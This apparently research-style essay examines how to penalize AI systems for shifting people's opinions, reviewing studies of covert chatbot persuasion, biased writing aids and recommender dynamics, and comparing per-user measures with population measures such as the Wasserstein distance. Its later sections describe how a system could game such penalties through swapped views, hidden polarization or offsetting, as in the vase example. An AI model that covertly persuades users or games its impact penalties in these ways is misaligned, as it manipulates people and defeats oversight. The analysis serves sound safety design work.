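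The covert chatbot could argue only when economic policy came up, and people seldom discuss it with chatbots. So the result is an estimate of how much persuasion fits into ordinary use. It is less informative about how strongly each remark affected readers.

The experiment also differs from the worrying case because the chatbot argued against each person's prior view, which moved supporters of the policy toward opposition and opponents toward support. If supporters and opponents were equally common and equally easy to move, the population's average position would not change, and opinions would move closer together. With 60% supporters and 40% opponents, the average would move by 0.0068 standard deviations, a fifth of the individual effect. Absolute scoring would give the same penalty in both cases, and also if the chatbot had pushed everyone in the same direction.

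The figure of 0.034 is therefore an estimate of how far individuals moved. Using it as a mean shift assumes that a chatbot with a fixed lean would move people just as far, but it might move them less, because some of the people it talks to already agree with it and have less room to move in its direction.

### Suggestions that finish the sentence

A writing aid can influence people more directly than a chatbot that addresses a topic only when it comes up, because it suggests words while they are deciding what to say. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) called this "latent persuasion" in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They proposed that a model makes some views easier to express than others, much as a default setting does with choices, and that it can do this by accident.

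Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which had hidden instructions to produce text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad. Both the posts and people's answers in a later survey moved towards the view in the suggestions. The researchers chose a strong bias to find out what such a tool could do, rather than what existing tools were doing.

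*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended this to more contested questions, including the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardized testing. In two preregistered experiments run by Naaman's team, 2,582 people wrote short essays, some with biased suggestions and some without. For example, if someone writing about whether to make the death penalty illegal began with "In my view", the model might complete the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

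According to Science News, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who didn't. This included people who hadn't accepted any of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who had AI help said the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like the ones on commercial chatbots did not protect them.

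Half a point is a much larger effect than Kalla's. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, half a point would be about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the effect of Kalla's openly persuasive conversation. The settings explain at least part of the difference. Everyone in the autocomplete experiments had to write about the issue, the researchers deliberately made the suggestions one-sided, and participants gave their opinions soon after the task rather than weeks later. An everyday writing aid would usually be less biased, and people would rarely use it to write about the death penalty.

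People who rejected every suggestion also changed their opinions, which is the more worrying result for a penalty. A designer who inferred influence from accepted suggestions would miss these changes. Asking users whether the tool seems biased would miss them too, since most users thought it was fair.

### Do models lean the same way?

If each model leaned in a random direction, many of the pushes that people received from different models would cancel out across society. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the models' leans agree. They gave nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) arguments and social media posts written by people on 13 contested topics. They instructed the models to turn the arguments into posts or improve the existing posts, while preserving the writer's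 voice and meaning.

To measure the tilt, the researchers trained classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), then subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. They left out rewrites that switched sides, because a user would be unlikely to post those. The remaining rewrites still expressed the writer's view, but more strongly or more weakly.

Gemma's rewrites of social media posts leaned in favour of every topic except atheism, which they leaned against. The 95% credible intervals excluded zero for every topic. The other models mostly showed similar patterns, though the tilt was not statistically significant for a few model and topic pairs. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models may be similar because they were trained on much the same internet text. Gemma's rewrites leaned in favour of feminism, the same direction in which GPT-4o moved people in the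 experiment by Frantzi and colleagues.

A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict the tilt of its rewrites. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was only 0.41. When asked about atheism, the models expressed a favourable view, but they tended to edit posts in the opposite direction.

This is good evidence that the pushes are aligned, but it is evidence about texts. To estimate the effect on people, the paper uses a mathematical model in which everyone starts with an innate opinion and repeatedly adjusts it towards what they read. A person's new opinion is a weighted average:

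new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they see

The weight λ represents stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI edits every post, pulling it part of the way towards a fixed point ν:

edited opinion = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.3, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7. The AI edits each post to read as 0.52, a tilt of 0.02. Readers' opinions move to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.514. They then write new posts based on these opinions, and the AI edits those posts upward to about 0.533. Opinions then rise to 0.523 and eventually settle at about 0.538. The lasting shift is 0.038, almost twice the original tilt.

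Under some simplifying assumptions about the network, the paper proves that the lasting shift equals the one-off tilt multiplied by:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The multiplier is 1.9 in this example. It falls to about 0.6 when λ is 0.6, so a stubborn population dampens the tilt instead of amplifying it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the tilts they had measured for Gemma. For opinion on abortion, with 60% of users having the AI edit their posts, the lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt. This was the largest amplification in any setting they tried, and it depends on the assumption that people keep averaging the opinions around them. Nobody has observed amplification of this size in a real population.

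Even without amplification, a penalty that covers only the editing tool's users would leave out the people who read the edited posts. Those readers may change their minds even when the user doesn't.

A platform can also point its nudges in one direction through the instructions it gives a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on X in which the company's model, Grok, explains posts to readers. Using X's published instructions, they had Grok generate 1,170 claims about 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. The claims supported the post's stance more often when the post was pro-life, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38). One of the four guidelines told Grok, among other things, to challenge "mainstream narratives". When the researchers removed that guideline, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

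This pro-life lean is the opposite of the lean towards abortion rights in Gemma's rewrites, so different products may partly offset one another on some topics. But everyone who reads explanations on one platform receives text shaped by the same instructions, and a single guideline can slant all of that text in one direction.

### Is the real-world risk overstated?

Most of the alarming evidence about AI persuasion comes from experiments in which people agree to have a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues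 and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The models moved people's attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

Effects of this kind can last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If Kalla's effect of 0.36 faded at that rate, 0.13 to 0.15 would remain after a month, about four times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument.

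Kalla, who co-authored one of the large survey experiments, concludes that such experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that models are already persuasive and the difficult part is getting people's attention.

A result from Hackenburg and colleagues is another reason to expect passing remarks to persuade less. When they limited a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it lost its advantage over coached debaters. They attribute the usual advantage to how much information a model can deliver quickly, and a passing remark in an answer about something else contains very little information.

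Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no sign that AI persuasion affected the 2026 US midterm elections. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated ads, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

These arguments are strongest against the fear that campaigns will use AI to persuade large numbers of voters. They are weaker for tools that people already use, since someone who asks a chatbot a question or accepts help with a post is already paying attention to the tool. Tadepalli explicitly excludes cases such as an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. Kalla's experiment covers everyday chatbot use, and its small effect is a good reason to doubt that a covertly biased chatbot would transform anyone's politics.

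But an effect that is negligible for each person can still decide a close vote if it pushes everyone the same way, and Kalla's experiment did not test that. The midterm results can't rule out such an effect either, because a one-way nudge of 0.034 standard deviations in an evenly divided electorate would change the margin by about 2.7 points, less than the polling error Tadepalli describes.

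## How a penalty on the population's distribution works

A population penalty uses only the distribution of people's opinions. The designer estimates this distribution both with the AI system and under the baseline, and penalizes the distance between the two. Averaging the opinions of a million people can reveal a nudge too small to detect in any one of them.

The penalty stays the same if people swap opinions with each other, so the designer doesn't have to work out what a particular person would have thought without the system. The designer can even compare two different groups of people, as in a randomized trial. But the designer can no longer score one user at a time during training, because how one person's change of opinion affects the penalty depends on everyone else's opinions.

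### From the average to the whole distribution

The simplest population penalty is the size of the *mean shift*, the change in the population's average position. The mean shift equals the average of people's induced changes with their signs kept, because the difference between two averages is the average of the individual differences. In the made-up population of 1,000 people, the penalty is 0.1 for changes A and B but zero for C and D.

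Adding the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, extends the penalty to D, because moving the two camps from ±5 to ±6 raises the variance from 25 to 36. C still has no effect on the penalty.

*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) combines engagement with a polarization term of roughly this kind. In its simplest form, the term is the sum of everyone's squared positions, which grows with both the variance and the distance of the mean from zero. The term has no baseline, so it penalizes strong opinions whether or not the recommender caused them. A recommender could therefore improve its score by pulling people with long-held views towards the centre. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, also penalize polarization, but add a penalty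 for moving away from the opinions the network would settle on without recommendations.

Even together, the mean and the variance don't determine a distribution. Suppose the camps at −5 and +5 break up, leaving 125 people at −10, 750 at 0 and 125 at +10. The mean is still 0 and the variance is still 25, although everyone has moved by at least five points and most people are now in the middle. Measuring the distance between the whole distributions is a simpler way to catch cases like this than adding more statistics.

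### Moving piles of people

In 1781 the mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least carrying. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) uses this problem to introduce the Wasserstein distance. For opinions, the pile is the distribution of people along the opinion scale at baseline, and the ditch is their distribution with the system.

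A plan states how many people to carry from each point to each other point. It is a permitted plan if it uses up all the old piles and completes all the new ones. Its cost is the average distance it carries people, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest permitted plan:

W₁ = minimum over permitted plans of the sum of |x − y| × (share of people carried from x to y)

If everyone starts at 0 and half the population ends up at −1 and half at +1, no rule that sends everyone at 0 to the same place can describe the change. Leonid Kantorovich solved this problem in 1942 by allowing a plan to send people who start at the same point to different points.

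The plan with the least average movement is easy to find on a single scale, where Chewi and colleagues prove that keeping people in order is always optimal. The designer matches the lowest baseline position with the lowest position under the system, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, then averages the gaps. When the two camps break up into three groups, this plan moves 125 people from −5 to −10, 375 from −5 to 0, 375 from +5 to 0, and 125 from +5 to +10. Every gap is 5, so the Wasserstein distance is 5, even though the mean and variance haven't changed.

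There is also a formula that doesn't require any matching. If F(t) is the share of people at or below point t, then:

W₁ = area between the curves F(t) under the baseline and F(t) with the system

In change B, ten people go from −5 to +5. At every position between the two camps, the share of people at or below that position falls from 50% to 49%. This difference of 0.01 over ten points of the scale gives a distance of 0.1.

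The same distance is common in research on performative prediction, which studies models that change the population they make predictions about. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), for example, uses it to measure how much the population's distribution depends on the deployed model.

Suppose opinions in a large population follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Moving everyone up by 0.1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. Moving a random half up by 0.1 and the other half down gives only about 0.004, because people who leave any part of the scale are mostly replaced by others who move there. A per-user penalty with absolute scoring would be 0.1 in both cases. The designer can therefore give the population penalty enough weight to discourage a one-way push without discouraging small changes in all directions.

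This works because opinions are spread out. In the made-up population, each camp sits at a single point with nobody nearby to replace those who move, so scattered nudges of 0.1 would also give a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The mean shift would still distinguish the two cases.

The Wasserstein distance limits how much an average over the population can change, as long as moving a person any distance changes their contribution to the average by at most that distance. If the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, such an average can have changed by at most 0.1. One example is the average distance from the midpoint. In change D it rises from 5 to 6, which is the most that the Wasserstein distance of 1 allows.

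The share of people in favour of a policy doesn't qualify, because a person's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 when their opinion crosses the midpoint. Shifting everyone's opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the same direction produces a Wasserstein distance of 0.034 standard deviations, yet it can reverse a close vote. A designer mainly worried about votes would have to choose a high penalty weight or measure the share in favour directly.

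### Four measures in order

The population measures and the per-user measures fit into a single chain:

size of the mean shift ≤ Wasserstein distance ≤ average individual change ≤ root-mean-square individual change

The average individual change is the average size of the opinion changes that the AI causes in people, ignoring direction. The root-mean-square change is the square root of the average squared change, which converts the squared score back to points on the opinion scale.

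The first inequality holds because every permitted plan changes the population's average by the same amount, the mean shift. Upward and downward moves can partly cancel in the average, but both add to the distance carried, so that distance can't be smaller than the mean shift.

The middle inequality holds because one permitted plan matches each person with themselves, moving them from their baseline position to the position they hold with the system. The average distance moved under this plan is the average individual change. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance moved under any permitted plan, so it can't be higher than the average individual change.

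Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) use the same argument in *Performative Power* to study a digital platform's power over its users. They define this power as the largest average individual change the platform could cause with any action available to it. They show, by "mapping each participant to themselves", that a platform with little power over individuals can't shift the distribution much. But a small shift in the distribution doesn't imply small individual changes, as change C shows.

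The last inequality holds because squaring gives extra weight to large changes. The two measures are equal only if everyone moves equally far.

At each point on the scale, the average individual change includes everyone who crosses it, while the Wasserstein distance includes only the difference between the number crossing upward and the number crossing downward. The two measures are therefore equal when no point has people crossing it in both directions. This happens when everyone moves the same way, and also when everyone keeps their rank, as in D, where the lower camp moves down and the upper camp moves up.

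| Change | Mean shift | Wasserstein distance | Average individual change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone moves up by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B: ten people go from −5 to +5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| C: 250 people on each side swap sides | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.07 |
| D: each side moves one point outward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Where the numbers in a row jump, the measures to the left of the jump leave something out. In D, they leave out movement that preserves the mean. In C, they leave out churn, meaning individual movement that cancels out in the distribution. In B, they leave out the concentration of change on a few people. A system could learn to exploit any of these gaps.

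The uniform nudge in A scores 0.1 on every measure, so at the same weight, a population penalty penalizes it no more than an absolute per-user penalty does. The population penalty has two advantages. It penalizes scattered changes less, which leaves room for a higher weight, and the mean shift is much easier to detect through noisy measurements.

Squaring the mean shift would make the penalty grow with the square of the total movement, but it would also penalize small shifts very little.

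A population penalty can sometimes detect concentration. W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, squares the distances before averaging them, then takes the square root of the average. It gives 1 for change B, the same as the root-mean-square change, because nobody is between the two camps, so some people must have crossed the whole gap.

When opinions fill the scale, W₂ can also miss that change is concentrated in a few people. Suppose ten people are at the whole numbers from 0 to 9, one at each number. If the person at 0 jumps to 10, there is one person at each number from 1 to 10, as if all ten had moved up by one. The average individual change is 1 in both cases, but the root-mean-square change is about 3.2 for the single jump and 1 for the shared move. No measure of the population's distribution can distinguish the two cases, because they produce the same distribution.

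**Do people change places in practice?** If people mostly kept their rank, churn would be a minor concern and the Wasserstein distance would be close to the average individual change. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people kept their rank in two large online deliberative polls covering 32 countries, where participants answered survey questions before and after discussing the issues. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares pairs of participants and is 1 if every pair stays in the same order and −1 if every pair reverses.

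People's opinions changed rank more when they deliberated than when they only answered the survey twice. The survey-only comparison matters because random variation in answers would change people's ranks without deliberation too. So a population penalty would partly miss the opinion change even in deliberation, a process many people admire for how it changes minds.

### Should a population's opinions stay the same?

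A population penalty, like a per-user one, applies to opinion changes caused by learning as well as manipulation. If a chatbot correctly tells a million people that a medicine has a dangerous side effect, support for the medicine should fall, but the penalty discourages that change.

Evidence about a shared question is a particular problem for population penalties because it tends to move everyone's opinions in the same direction, so none of the movement cancels out. When people learn different things relevant to their own circumstances, more of the movement cancels out and the penalty is smaller.

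A designer can rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty only if the reward depends on whether the information is true, and rewards based on engagement or user approval may not. A better option is to change the baseline to the opinions people would hold after considering an issue under good conditions, which would be the equivalent, for a whole population, of Kanwal and Tran's human tutor.

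For this purpose, a population penalty has an advantage over a per-user one because the designer only has to predict how opinions would be distributed after careful thought, not what each person would conclude. Researchers have already run experiments that help to estimate this distribution.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups and let them question experts who disagree. They then repeat the survey. The change in the group's answers estimates how public opinion would change if people had the time and information to think an issue through.

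Hewitt and colleagues based DeliberationBench on this idea. They took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, climate policy and the design of chatbots. They tested six chatbots: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked participants in the discussion group to explore their own views and treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion after these conversations with the average change in the original poll.

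Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the conversations, both for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). These p-values are evidence of an association, but they don't measure how closely the sizes of the shifts matched.

The control group, which talked about travel, showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This suggests that discussing the issue produced the association, but the control group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so an association would have been harder to detect. In the discussion group, the association also held within groups defined by political party and by initial opinion.

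The six models had similar effects on opinions. Their effects differed on one of the twelve topics, emissions targets (p = 0.01), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants' ratings of the models differed much more than the models' effects on their views, so a chatbot that people find less compelling doesn't necessarily influence them less. GPT-5 scored lower than the others on most qualities, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored well.

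The spread of opinion is where the chatbots and the polls parted ways.

| | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviation, American politics | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Change in standard deviation, AI chatbots | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Change in the gap between the average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The partisan gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount in the polls (p = 0.02), while the small change after the conversations was not significant (p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without establishing it, that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, whereas a discussion group includes people who disagree.

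The chatbots would therefore look fairly good if we compared only mean shifts, and probably less good if we compared the full distributions. We could not tell from either comparison whether the same kinds of people changed their minds in both settings.

Suppose deliberation would raise average support for a proposal from 5.0 to 6.0 on a ten-point scale, and a chatbot raises it to 5.8. The mean shift is 0.8 if measured from the starting average, but only 0.2 if measured from the average that deliberation would produce, so using the second baseline removes most of the penalty.

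But a chatbot that left opinions at 5.0 would now incur a penalty of 1.0. Training would push it to persuade people of whatever the poll's participants had concluded, by any means that worked. A designer could avoid this by penalizing only averages outside the range from 5.0 to 6.0, but the chatbot could then manipulate people without penalty as long as the average stayed in that range.

Hewitt and colleagues do not propose their benchmark as a training target. A chatbot could match the polls while influencing people quite differently from how a discussion would, and a chatbot with better information might be right to move people in the opposite direction. They recommend investigating large differences case by case, especially any that benefit the company behind the model.

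The polls aren't a neutral standard either, because someone has to choose the briefing materials and the ideal of deliberation behind them comes from Western liberal democracies. All the data are American. The comparison is between random samples polled from 2019 to 2023 and people recruited later through an online platform, so some differences may reflect who took part and when.

Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A question that has only just become controversial may have no deliberative poll at all, and this is when a designer would most want to know whether a chatbot is informing the public or steering it.

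## Swapped views, polarization and offsetting pushes

A system trained with a population penalty can change many people's minds with little penalty if the changes cancel out in whatever the penalty measures. When people swap views, the distribution stays the same, so no measure of it changes. Equal and opposite pushes leave the average unchanged, and a system that learns this may start pushing people it would otherwise have left alone to offset its other pushes.

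### A recommender that reshuffles opinions

In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan work out how a recommender could reshuffle a population's opinions without changing their distribution. Each user's opinion is a number, and so is each recommendation. At every step, the user's opinion becomes a weighted average:

next opinion = α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation

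Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.7. A user who starts at 0 and keeps seeing a recommendation at 1 moves to 0.2, then to 0.34, and eventually settles at 0.67.

The recommender cannot observe a user's opinion. It only receives a reward, such as clicks, which is higher when the recommendation is closer to that opinion. It repeats whichever recommendation has earned the most reward from that user so far, and every T steps it tries a new one at random.

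In the simplest case, the recommender picks one random recommendation for each user and never tries another. The user's opinion then settles at:

final opinion = η × initial opinion + (1 − η) × recommendation, where η = α/(1 − β)

So η is the share of the initial opinion that remains. Suppose initial opinions and recommendations both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Lanzetti and colleagues show that the squared Wasserstein distance (W₂²) between the initial and final distributions is σ²(1 − √(η² + (1 − η)²))², while the average squared individual change is 2σ²(1 − η)². The table gives both as multiples of σ².

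| Share of initial opinion that survives (η) | Squared distance between distributions | Average squared individual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.044 | 1.125 |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 2 |

When η is close to 0, people end up with the opinion the system recommended, whatever they thought before. The recommendations have the same distribution as the original opinions, so the population looks unchanged, even though individuals have changed as much as if each had traded opinions with a randomly chosen person.

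The middle rows are more worrying for a designer because, as η falls from 0.5 towards 0, the average squared individual change quadruples while the distance between the distributions shrinks to zero. If a system could choose how strongly to influence people, a population penalty would give it an incentive to replace their opinions completely instead of stopping halfway.

This result depends on the recommendations having the same distribution as people's opinions. That is plausible on a platform where users write the posts, but less so where the content leans one way. In one of the paper's simulations, opinions started evenly spread between 0 and 2, while the recommendations were centred on 0. The whole distribution of opinions moved towards the recommendations.

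Each user also has to receive consistent content. If the recommender picks at random at every step, the recommendations average out and people's opinions gather in the middle. With α at 0 and β at 0.8, the paper's formula gives a final standard deviation one third of the original. A penalty on the full distribution would capture this narrowing.

Further simulations covered a wider range of cases, with initial opinions spread evenly between −2 and 2, recommendations following a normal distribution with variance 1, and the recommender trying new content at intervals of 1 to 21 steps. When α was small, individual opinions changed most in the settings where the distribution changed least, and vice versa. The pattern faded as α rose to 0.2, because users who stay attached to their initial opinions can't swap views.

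Lanzetti and colleagues scale each set of results by its largest value, so these simulations don't show the relative size of the two kinds of change. We can calculate both for the simplest case, where α is 0 and each user gets a single recommendation. The average individual change is 1.25, and the ordinary Wasserstein distance is 0.24.

The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out a lot. Users don't influence one another, they all have the same α and β, and they can't ignore a recommendation. The recommender is also much simpler than a real one, which would learn from similar users too. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds social influence and lets users click less often once their opinions have drifted too far from where they began. In a simulation of 10,000 such users, opinions stayed close to what social influence alone would have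 produced. But people can only protect themselves this way if they notice their opinions drifting, and most participants in the autocomplete experiments by Naaman's team thought the biased suggestions were balanced.

### Following agents from one stance to another

Detecting swaps requires following individuals, which is easy in a simulation. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of agents with each stance and how often agents move between stances. The researchers gave 200 language model agents profiles based on real Reddit users and had them discuss four topics for 50 rounds. They then repeated the discussions with 80 additional AI agents, which always argued against the majority's initial view.

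The table shows the final stances of the 200 human-like agents, first without the AI agents and then with them. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the minimum share of agents whose final stance differed between the two runs.

| Topic | In favour | No clear stance | Against | Smallest share that must differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 84.5% → 76.0% | 8.0% → 4.0% | 7.5% → 20.0% | 12.5% |
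| Capitalism | 89.4% → 58.8% | 8.5% → 6.0% | 2.0% → 35.2% | 33.2% |
| Feminism | 79.5% → 75.5% | 20.5% → 24.0% | 0.0% → 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Brexit | 8.0% → 29.5% | 81.0% → 69.5% | 11.0% → 1.0% | 21.5% |

The true share could be much higher than the last column, because agents who change places leave no trace in the totals.

The totals for Brexit also fit more than one explanation. Opponents may have switched directly to favouring it, or they may have lost their clear stance while other agents without one came to favour it. He and colleagues examined the movements between stances and found that the AI agents led some agents who were heading towards no clear stance to favour Brexit instead.

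However, movements between stances are harder to measure than totals. Another language model labelled each post, and the best labelling model tested agreed with existing labels 96% of the time. If its errors were independent, an agent that never changed its mind would appear to change stance in about 8% of rounds. Measurement error inflates the average individual change in a survey in the same way.

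Compassionate arguments shifted the totals more than moral condemnation did, and their effects were spread broadly across the population. Condemnation disproportionately affected agents with strong prior commitments. It seems the milder form of influence if we look only at totals, but that is doubtful if we care about people's firmest convictions.

These are language models imitating Reddit users, so the percentages are weak evidence of how far real people would move. The experiment is more useful for showing what a designer could learn by recording individual changes as well as totals.

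### Does a swap harm anyone?

Suppose an AI system persuades one supporter of a policy to oppose it and one opponent to support it. One can reasonably argue that this does no harm. A national vote would have the same result, and neither side has become larger or more extreme. If both people heard good arguments and are glad they changed their minds, it is hard to see who could complain. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier AI safety paper on the general point: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

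The argument for adding up individual changes is that when two people swap views, one person's change does not compensate the other. In the model by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, a user benefits from content but bears a cost that grows with the distance between their final and initial opinions, so two users who swap views both bear this cost. The cost is an assumption of the model, not a finding about people, but it is plausible, since someone who had been manipulated would probably not feel better on learning that the system had manipulated someone else in the opposite direction.

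Totals also leave out whether a belief is right for the person who holds it. Suppose a medicine helps half the population and harms the other half, and everyone knows which half they belong to. If a system swaps the two groups' beliefs, half the population will still think they should take the medicine, but everyone will be wrong about whether they should.

Election results can change even when a party's national support doesn't. Where voters elect representatives by district, a party that gains supporters in a safe district and loses the same number in a marginal one may lose a seat.

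The argument that swaps are harmless is therefore strongest for a single national vote on a question where no one's view suits them better than the opposite view would. For most other purposes, a designer has good reason to care about swaps.

### Polarization around a steady average

Unlike a swap, polarization changes the distribution, so whether a penalty detects it depends on the measure. The table compares three changes to the same two camps at −5 and +5, all of which leave the average at zero. "Threshold" is a per-user penalty that ignores changes of up to 0.5.

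| Change | Mean shift | Wasserstein distance | Average squared individual change | Threshold | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each camp moves 1 point outward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +11 |
| Each camp moves 0.4 points outward | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | +4.16 |
| Each camp moves 1 point inward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −9 |

A penalty on the mean shift misses all three cases. A per-user penalty can also miss polarization, because the threshold misses the smaller outward move even though that move widens the gap between the camps by 0.8 points.

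In the first and third rows, every measure except the variance has the same value, even though the camps move apart in one and closer together in the other. A penalty on the Wasserstein distance would therefore discourage a chatbot from helping people find common ground as strongly as from driving them apart. A designer who objects specifically to polarization could penalize only increases in variance.

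But the variance doesn't always match how polarized people think the population is. *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization* presents a model in which people judge differences of opinion relative to the variety within their own group, so they perceive the population as more polarized when members of their group become more alike. If two camps stay centred on −5 and +5 while the standard deviation within each falls from 2 to 1, the population's variance drops from 29 to 26, but under this model people would perceive more polarization.

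### When separate issues line up

All these measures cover one issue at a time. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, argue that polarization also depends on how people's views on different issues are related. In their example, half of a population prefers green and half yellow, while half prefers circles and half triangles. If the two preferences are independent, a quarter of the population holds each of the four combinations. If they are perfectly aligned, half prefer green circles and half prefer yellow triangles, but colour and shape are each still split 50/50.

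In a population of 1,000, getting from one situation to the other takes only 500 changes. The 250 people who like green triangles switch to circles, and the 250 who like yellow circles switch to triangles. Nobody changes their preferred colour, and the changes in preferred shape cancel out.

If we score each preference as 0 or 1, the mean shift, the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance are all zero on each issue separately. A per-user penalty would register an average of 0.5 changed answers per person. A Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of combinations would also register 0.5, because the number of people holding each combination has changed. Alignment is therefore easier to detect than a pure swap if the designer measures the issues together.

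Baldassarri and Gelman consider alignment the aspect of polarization most likely to affect social integration and political stability. Two neighbours who disagree about taxes may agree about abortion, which makes it harder for either to see the other as an enemy. If every issue divides people the same way, society splits into two camps even if nobody's view on any single issue has become more extreme.

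They also describe a model with four issues. Opinions on each issue follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and every pair of issues has the same correlation, r. The variance of people's average position across the four issues is (1 + 3r)/4, which grows from 0.25 to 1 as r rises from 0 to 1. More people then hold extreme views overall, although the distribution on each issue stays the same.

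Comparing every combination of views quickly becomes impossible as the number of issues grows. Even with only two possible answers per issue, the 47 issues in the paper's data would give about 141 trillion combinations. A designer could instead penalize changes in the correlation within each of the 1,081 pairs of issues.

Such a penalty would still need a baseline, because alignment changes without AI too. Using American surveys from 1972 to 2004, Baldassarri and Gelman found that the average correlation between pairs of issues rose by only 0.02 per decade, while the correlation between issues and party identification rose by 0.05. They concluded that people were mainly sorting themselves into the party that matched their views. Later research by Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, finds that Americans'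 positions on different issues are now increasingly aligned as well.

It isn't clear how much AI systems contribute to alignment. In an experiment reported in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side against an AI partner softened their stance on the issue they discussed, but their views on three other issues didn't change. This suggests that a single conversation won't change someone's political views more broadly.

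A recommender might more easily align people's views across issues without changing the totals. If it shows people what similar users like, someone who shares a group's view on guns may start to see that group's posts about taxes and climate. This would push people with different views on one issue in opposite directions on another.

### Cancelling a change later

Swaps and alignment can happen by accident, but a penalty can cause offsetting, where a second change cancels the first. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. If the robot does nothing, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks.

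Suppose the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted. The vase breaks in that baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot gets a penalty at every step after rescuing it. The robot scores highest by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back so that it breaks.

In simple simulations, agents learned to do this with five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline. With a sixth, they did it some of the time. The other two penalized only irreversible changes. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agents received no penalty for it and had nothing to cancel.

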